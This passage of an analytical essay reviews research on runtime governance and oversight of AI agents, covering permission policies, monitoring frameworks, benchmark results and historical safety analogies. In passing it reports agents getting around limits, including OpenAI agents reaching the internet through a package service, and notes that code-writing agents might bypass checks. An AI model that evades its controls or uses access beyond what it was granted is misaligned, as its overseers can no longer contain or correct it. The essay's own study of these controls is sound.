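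One of Waymo's November recalls involved a car that lost sight of a police officer and seems to have driven on because its picture of the road no longer included the officer. An analyst using Leveson's method could have identified that hazard before the first passenger got in, but estimating how often it would happen requires data on how well the car keeps track of people it can't see. The method is also harder to apply to an agent with a command line, because nobody can list every command it might run.

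Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Once a machine does the routine work, the operator mostly watches, which people do badly for long periods. The operator must also take over when the machine fails, using skills that have faded from disuse. *Ironies of Automation* suggests that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Bainbridge anticipated both the inattentive testers in Anthropic's study and the retired pump operators at the imagined waterworks. But Anthropic had to measure how many dangerous commands the testers would stop, because nobody could have calculated that from Bainbridge's account.

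Computer scientists had also worked on permissions for decades. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, and PocketOS's powerful token violated it half a century later. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) reviews later work, including usage control, which keeps checking a permission while someone is using it, and attribute-based control, which bases permission on circumstances as well as identity.

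According to Qin and colleagues, Law-Governed Interaction, a scheme for earlier software agents, had an outside mechanism enforce the rules instead of trusting each agent to obey them. Other researchers distinguished blocking a forbidden action from penalising it afterwards. Penalties are a weak tool for today's agents because, as Amazon's Brandwine pointed out, they don't fear losing a job. Access control can ensure that software enforces a rule, but somebody still has to choose the right rule.

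Telukunta and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much oversight is enough. They start from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law, set out in the 1950s, that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it must counter. They apply it to agents by requiring that the variety of situations people can handle, multiplied by a factor for the help they get from software, at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

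The counts in Ashby's law depend on how someone groups the behaviour. The bank's refund agent, with six tools and eight steps, has about 1.7 million possible sequences of tool calls, far more than a clerk has responses. If the bank sorts the sequences by whether they pay the right customer, a clerk who can tell the two groups apart needs only two responses, approve and refuse. Sorting them is the hard part, and Ashby's law gives no method for it.

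The objection that theory already existed is therefore right about the plainest failures. PocketOS needed a token with narrower permissions, and Knight Capital needed to connect its limit to something that could stop trading, and neither fix required new theory. The objection is much weaker for quantities such as how often an agent will fail or how many approvals a person can handle, because those depend on facts about models and people that nobody had collected.

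### Rules about whole sequences of actions

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, start from the fact that two harmless actions can be harmful together. They define a policy as a function that software evaluates before each action:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the path (everything the agent has done so far in the task), s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record covering all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. An ordinary permission is a simple case that depends only on the agent and the type of action, and returns 0 for allowed or 1 for forbidden. A written instruction isn't a policy in this sense, because nothing checks the proposed action against it.

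To see the difference, suppose the furniture shop's agent may read customer records and email couriers. The shop rates its data for sensitivity from 0 to 5, and customers' addresses and payment details get a 4. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies applies whenever an action sends data outside the organisation. It divides the rating of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the maximum possible rating.

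| Proposed action, in order | Highest sensitivity read so far | Ordinary permission | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a courier to ask about delivery times | 0 | Allowed | 0 |
| Read the customer records | 0 | Allowed | 0 |
| Email the courier again | 4 | Allowed | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The agent has permission for every step, and the two emails are the same type of action. Only the second could leak the customer records, but a rule can't treat it differently without taking account of the path. If the shop blocks anything above 0.5, the second email isn't sent. This rule is crude because that email might contain only a delivery time, so Kaptein and colleagues let the software pause the agent and ask a person instead of ending the task.

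This improves on testing sequences one by one because the software checks each path as the agent takes it, so it doesn't need a list of all 1.7 million. If every action must pass through the check, the rule covers sequences nobody thought of.

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that this "if" is an assumption about how the system is built, and that an agent able to write and run code might get around it. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they reached the internet through a package service. Even a check applied to every action can give the wrong result. Qin and colleagues report a proof that every action passes through their control layer for robots, yet the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions in 1,000 randomised simulations. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%.

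Kaptein and colleagues also suggest how an organisation could decide how much oversight is enough. It would choose a budget for violations, such as an expected 0.1 tasks that break a policy, and get as much useful work as it can from its agents within that budget. The calculation has to include useful work because otherwise the organisation could meet the budget by blocking every task.

The budget is meaningful only if a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of a violation. Checking this to within five percentage points would require people to judge about 320 actions with that score (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²), then do the same for other scores and other policies. Very rare violations would need far more cases, for the same reason that Waymo can't yet draw conclusions about deaths. Kaptein and colleagues call this calibration "the central open problem" and say that there aren't yet enough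 labelled records to do it. Their paper reports no experiments. The working version they describe, from a company where two of them work, treats the scores as measures of severity, not probabilities.

Combining policies adds another difficulty. If several apply to one action, the total score is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a total of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, so the shop would block the action even though each policy's score is low. That total is the true chance of a violation only if the policies are independent. If all twenty reword the same concern about leaks, the true chance is still about 5%.

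### A condition for acting

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a general condition for letting an agent act. The software estimates S, the agent's capacity to act correctly on the evidence available, and B, an upper bound on the risk that nobody can observe directly. It allows the action only if S ≥ B + ε, where ε is a safety margin. B has three parts: how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, how unevenly the system treats different groups of people, and how much worse an action is as part of a sequence than it looks on its own.

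Marín and Chaudhary present the condition as a design principle, not a theorem. In effect, an agent should act when the evidence in its favour outweighs the risk. Few people would dispute this, so the condition's value depends on whether anyone can measure S and B.

Each part of B has a stand-in that software can calculate. The stand-in for drift, for example, is a statistical distance between the agent's recent and earlier actions. But the stand-ins have different units, and the software calculates a weighted average of safety margins for drift, fairness and stability rather than adding up the stand-ins and comparing the total with S. It uses separate rules to detect dangerous sequences. Nobody has shown that the estimate is an upper bound on the unobserved risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could without waiting for the harm to appear.

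In one of the framework's own examples, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just under the $5,000 threshold that requires a second approval. The drift measure reaches about 0.002, far below its alarm level of 0.085, and the overall index stays healthy. A rule blocks the fifth transfer because it looks for at least three transfers to one destination that are each below the threshold but together above it. By then $19,200 has gone, although the third transfer already met those conditions. Someone who knew about this kind of fraud had to write the rule, so the framework didn't predict a new failure.

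In a second example, which involves loan applications, the system gradually starts blocking one group more often than others. At the 300th application, the framework forecasts that the overall index will reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but the fairness limit would be broken after only 181 more. The forecast is dangerously late for an alarm, although Marín and Chaudhary describe it as conservative. They rely on monitoring each limit separately to catch the problem sooner. Both examples use assumed numbers, and the paper reports no measured detection or error rates.

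### An experiment on written procedures

In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) drew on 321 sources to design a framework for organisations of AI agents, which predicts that more governance will bring better results. They then tested part of the framework on a healthcare benchmark of 75 tasks, 25 in each of three areas. In each task, an agent handles a simulated case, such as a doctor's request for an insurer to approve treatment, and succeeds only if it passes every required check.

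"Governance" here means text given to the agent. In the main comparison, the same agent did the same tasks with and without a procedure of about 5,200 characters placed before its instructions. In other runs, the agent got a single sentence telling it to confirm that its changes had been saved, or a description, based on the case's own policy and published standards, of what a finished case must contain.

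| Model and area | Passed with no added text | With the full procedure | With more specific text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, requests for approval | 24% | 40% | 68% (description of a finished case) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, insurers' decisions | 8% | 16% | 39% (description of a finished case) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, requests for approval | 28% | 28% | – |
| Qwen3.6, a smaller model, both areas | 10% | 5% | 20% (one sentence) |

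The samples are small. The Qwen figures represent two, one and four passes out of 20, and a score of 24% on 25 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 43%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the procedure raised the pass rate on requests for approval from 12% to 32% but lowered the average score on insurers' decisions by about a quarter of the full scale. Johnson and Naimi suspect that a long procedure takes up limited capacity that a weaker model needs for the task. That is plausible for Qwen, which did better with a shortened version, but it doesn't easily explain Gemini's mixed results.

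The 68% pass rate should be interpreted with particular caution because Johnson and Naimi had refined the descriptions using failures on the same 25 tasks. When they removed the facts about each case and kept the general advice, the pass rate fell to 48%. They conclude that most of the improvement would carry over to other cases, but running the descriptions on new tasks would be a better test of that.

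The experiment measured whether agents finished their work correctly, not whether they avoided serious harm. It also included neither human approval nor enforced limits, so it can't show how much of either is enough. It does show that a framework built from 321 sources couldn't predict when one of its own procedures would help.

### Why theory came late

Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance the way they could for an ordinary program. The system described in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) builds the list during use. It refuses any action that nobody has defined, records the action's name and shows it to an operator, who can then write a rule for it. It keeps one entry for each type of action because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying repeatedly, whereas a person would read the message and stop. Oswal and Cadeddu work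 for the company that makes the system, and they report no measurements of how well it works.

This explains why nobody could write a complete rulebook in advance. It doesn't justify omitting a spending cap or giving an agent an access token with more permissions than it needs, because software can block everything outside a short list of allowed actions even if nobody knows what else the agent might try.

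Models also change faster than people can validate them. Johnson and Naimi's benchmark used an AI model to play the patient. When the supplier retired that model, the tests that relied on it stopped working properly until Johnson and Naimi switched to a newer one. The switch made old and new results hard to compare.

Shajari notes that the evidence used to justify a permission can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. A company may have tested a trading agent in calm markets, and an order approved then can still be queued when prices start to swing. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority, so software can reject an order approved under version 41 once version 42 has lowered the limit. So far, Shajari has tested it only with a simulated broker.

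But rapid change explains a shortage of current measurements better than it explains a shortage of theory. A good theory should still apply when a new model comes out, as Kaptein and colleagues' definition of a policy does.

The lack of shared data from real use is a more convincing explanation, because the formal papers lack this data. Kaptein and colleagues present equations, as do Marín and Chaudhary, but neither paper has the records needed to put numbers into them. Many failures appear only when agents do real work, and the companies involved hold most of the records. The public collections mostly leave out near-misses and cases where controls worked.

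Competition may have contributed too, though it probably explains why companies released agents so early better than it explains why nobody could calculate the risks. A company that holds back a product until a theory exists bears the whole cost of the delay, while its rivals can use the theory for free. But the allied cyber security agencies weren't competing to sell anything, and their guidance has no calculation of how much oversight is enough either.

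### How failures become lasting rules

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo et al., 2026) describes how an engineer can make progress without a theory. One author, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks using Claude agents to build a system that makes slides and other teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor inspected almost none of the agents' code, but after each failure decided whether it was an isolated bug or a sign of a missing rule. If a rule was missing, the professor built it into the project so that later agents would have to follow it.

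For example, parts of the program were supposed to stay separate, and at first a group of agents checked that they did. When the program grew too large for one agent to read at once, the checks became expensive and inconsistent. The engineer then catalogued the parts, with the boundaries and checks that applied to each, and ordinary software gradually took over the checking. In another case, agents kept breaking rules that nobody had told them about. The engineer had software select the rules for the files an agent was about to change and add them to the agent's instructions before it started.

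The engineer wrote 88 notes during the project. Davis and colleagues classified 35 as about controls, which catch a mistake after an agent makes it, and 20 as about architecture, which makes the mistake impossible. They list 41 mechanisms that came out of this work. The tests, checks, documentation and tools amounted to 1.16 million lines, about 2.75 times as many as the product. When one mechanism kept failing, the engineer added others, ending up with 14 for one set of problems between agents.

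The engineer later applied the same lessons from the start of two smaller projects. Early progress was faster, but new kinds of failure still appeared. This is the best evidence in the study that rules learned from failure only partly carry over to new work.

It is still a study of one expert who also helped analyse the results. A second researcher classified a sample of ten notes independently and mostly agreed, but nobody ran a comparison project without the rules or measured how many defects they prevented. Users also reported documents that passed accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning.

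The approach also depends on the first failure being tolerable. A badly converted slide is easy to replace, but the operators of a waterworks can't wait for mains to burst to learn what rules they need. In high-consequence settings, operators have to learn from near-misses and from failures in simulations and test copies. Davis and colleagues add that whoever notices a failure needs the authority to change the system, which may be harder to arrange in a large company than in a project with one engineer.

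### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Leveson's "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) compares software with high-pressure steam engines, which engineers built long before anyone understood the physics of heat. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills on a boiler that exploded at Greenwich in 1803. The boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

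The engine's designer, Richard Trevithick, fitted later boilers with two safety valves, one of which the operator couldn't adjust. He added this enforced limit 21 years before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines.

In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,500 people since 1816. A passage quoted in the mariners' forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* credits researchers at the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, with some useful findings about boilers. In 1838 Congress required inspections but gave inspectors no clear standard. A stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Boiler safety therefore depended more on experiments, tests and inspectors than on a complete theory of heat.

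The comparison with boilers is imperfect because agents have no single measure of danger like the pressure a boiler's gauge shows. Unlike boilers, some agents also look for ways around their limits. However, engineers can correct software much faster than they could replace thousands of boilers.

### What waiting would have cost

The best argument against waiting for a theory is that people would have gone without the benefits. Waymo's figures imply that by June 2026 its cars had been in about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, waiting for a complete theory would have given up that benefit. It would also have delayed the evidence, since nobody could have learned how the cars handle closed freeway lanes without driving them near some.

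Davis and colleagues give a smaller example. Commercial services that make documents accessible cost around $3 a page or slide, and many public universities hadn't paid for them, so instructors did the work by hand. The new system processes a whole set of the engineer's slides for about $1. Without such tools, students may wait longer for material they can use.

However, Waymo had permits, a safety case and years of testing before it carried the public in driverless cars. Its record supports acting before a complete theory exists, but only with evidence. Many of the controls missing in the other cases also required little time and no theory. For example, PocketOS could have moved its token out of the agent's reach in an afternoon.

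The argument is weakest where outsiders bear the risk. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's hacking tests and never agreed to them. OpenAI could have made those tests safer without a theory, since it already had monitoring that it hadn't turned on.
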